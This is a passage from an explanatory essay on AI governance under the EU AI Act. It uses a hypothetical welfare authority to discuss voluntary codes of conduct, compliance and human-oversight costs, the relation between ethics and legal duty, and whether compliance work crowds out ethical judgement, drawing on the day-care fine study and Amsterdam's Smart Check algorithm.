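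Unlike the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, these codes don't help anyone show compliance with the Act. Their main use is to make the extra parts of the principles more specific. The codes for any AI system need clear objectives and *key performance indicators*, which measure whether the organisation has met those objectives.

Suppose the authority also uses AI to translate letters into Arabic and Polish. The system is unlikely to be high-risk, but a bad translation could cause someone to miss an appeal deadline. A code drawn up by several cities could commit them to having 200 letters a month checked by a professional, and to suspending AI translation into a language if more than 1% of the letters in that language contain an error that could affect someone's rights. Such a code would be more demanding than the Act and more specific than UNESCO's principle of fairness.

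The same code could include a target for electricity use. This could be worthwhile for a service that runs a large language model on millions of documents, but probably not for the welfare tool, a small statistical model that uses very little electricity. UNESCO advises keeping the level of detail in proportion to a project's size and expected effects, and a code could sensibly do the same.

An organisation can usually leave an Article 95 code without penalty, so the codes are better suited to organisations that want to act well and need a method than to those unwilling to make the effort.

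### What the work costs

The best-known official figures come from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act and are now rather old:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verifying that it complies | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Human oversight by the organisation using it | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

The first two items add up to 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used such figures to warn that a small company could pay up to €400,000. But many companies already have a quality management system and would only have to adapt it.

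None of these figures includes the fundamental rights impact assessment, because the legislators added it later. The estimate for oversight also looks far too low for the welfare tool. If a caseworker spends 30 minutes on each of 5,000 flagged claims, at €40 an hour, the annual cost is

5,000 × 0.5 × €40 = €100,000.

That is more than twelve times the top of the Commission's range. Some of that cost isn't extra, because the authority would check some claims anyway. But an authority that budgeted €8,000 could pay for less than two and a half minutes of human oversight per claim, which would leave reviewers time to do little more than click "approve".

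Combining the two assessments saves a smaller amount. Suppose the Article 27 assessment takes 20 working days, UNESCO's takes 30, and 12 days of work are common to both. A combined assessment then takes 38 days instead of 50. At €400 a day, the cost falls from €20,000 to €15,200. These figures are invented, and consulting claimants properly could easily use up the saving. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, called assessing rights risks "good practice and good for business" because it creates legal certainty (FRA, 2025). That benefit is plausible, but harder to budget for than staff time.

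### Does ethics begin where legal duty ends?

One common view is that the law sets a minimum and ethics guides what to do beyond it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "soft ethics", which concerns what an organisation should do, or not do, once it complies with the rules. He also recognises "hard ethics", which helps decide what the rules should be.

This view describes part of the welfare case well. The authority might lawfully use the AI tool and still choose the payroll comparison, because it doesn't want to subject another 3,400 people to checks. It might publish its whole assessment when the law requires only a summary. The view is also useful in practice, because under it a company can't offer good intentions as a substitute for compliance.

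But the authority also needs ethical judgement to carry out the legal duty. Article 27 requires it to identify "specific risks of harm" but leaves open whether a month of anxiety about losing one's home is one of them. Someone also has to decide when oversight is good enough and how quickly to repay a person whose benefits were stopped by mistake. If the authority considers ethics only after finishing the template, it will already have made these decisions without noticing.

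Mantelero (2026) draws a better division between ethical review and rights assessment in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for EU-funded researchers that isn't official guidance. Ethical review covers whether a system fits the values of the communities where it operates, while a rights assessment covers the freedoms to which each person is legally entitled. The two can reach different conclusions. If most residents support tougher checks on claimants, the tool may fit local values and still violate a claimant's rights. It could also respect everyone's rights while a majority objects to an algorithm judging the poor. The authority therefore needs both assessments, but it doesn't have to finish one before starting the other.

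### Does compliance work crowd out ethical judgement?

The opposite worry is that a legal duty takes time and attention that people would otherwise give to ethics. The duty could also change how they think. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections rose at those centres and stayed high after the fine ended. The usual explanation is that parents began to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

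Something similar could happen at the welfare authority, where a project manager with a deadline has a six-part template that doesn't require a comparison with other methods. Once the template is complete, colleagues may regard the ethical question as settled. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. The data science team that filled in its responsible AI templates after finishing the work shows that the danger is real. But those templates were voluntary, so a legal duty can't have been the cause.

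The day-care study is also an imperfect comparison. The parents were already under social pressure to arrive on time, and the fine weakened it. In many public authorities, project managers have faced no similar pressure to study the effects of software, so the law has less to crowd out. A manager who now has to fill in a template might otherwise have done no assessment. Article 27 also looks less like a price than the fine did. The EU-wide fine limits for deployers cover Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for a missing assessment depends on national law, and may be small or absent for a public body.

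The two kinds of work coexisted in Amsterdam when the city developed Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications for investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that the city had consulted experts and a council representing benefit recipients, tested the model for bias and adjusted it. During a pilot in 2023, new biases appeared against different groups, and the city ended the project. Officials had to comply with data protection law throughout, but evidently could still exercise judgement. Amsterdam was unusually willing to examine its own work, though, so we can't infer from this one case what others would do, especially after the Act's high-risk rules apply.

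The welfare authority can therefore reduce the risk of crowding out by changing the order of the work. It should compare alternatives and consult claimants before the tender, and complete the Commission's template once it knows which system it might use. It should also decide in advance who can cancel the project and what result would lead them to do so. The authority can't leave that decision to the regulator, because Article 27 requires it to report the results of its assessment but doesn't require it to wait for approval.
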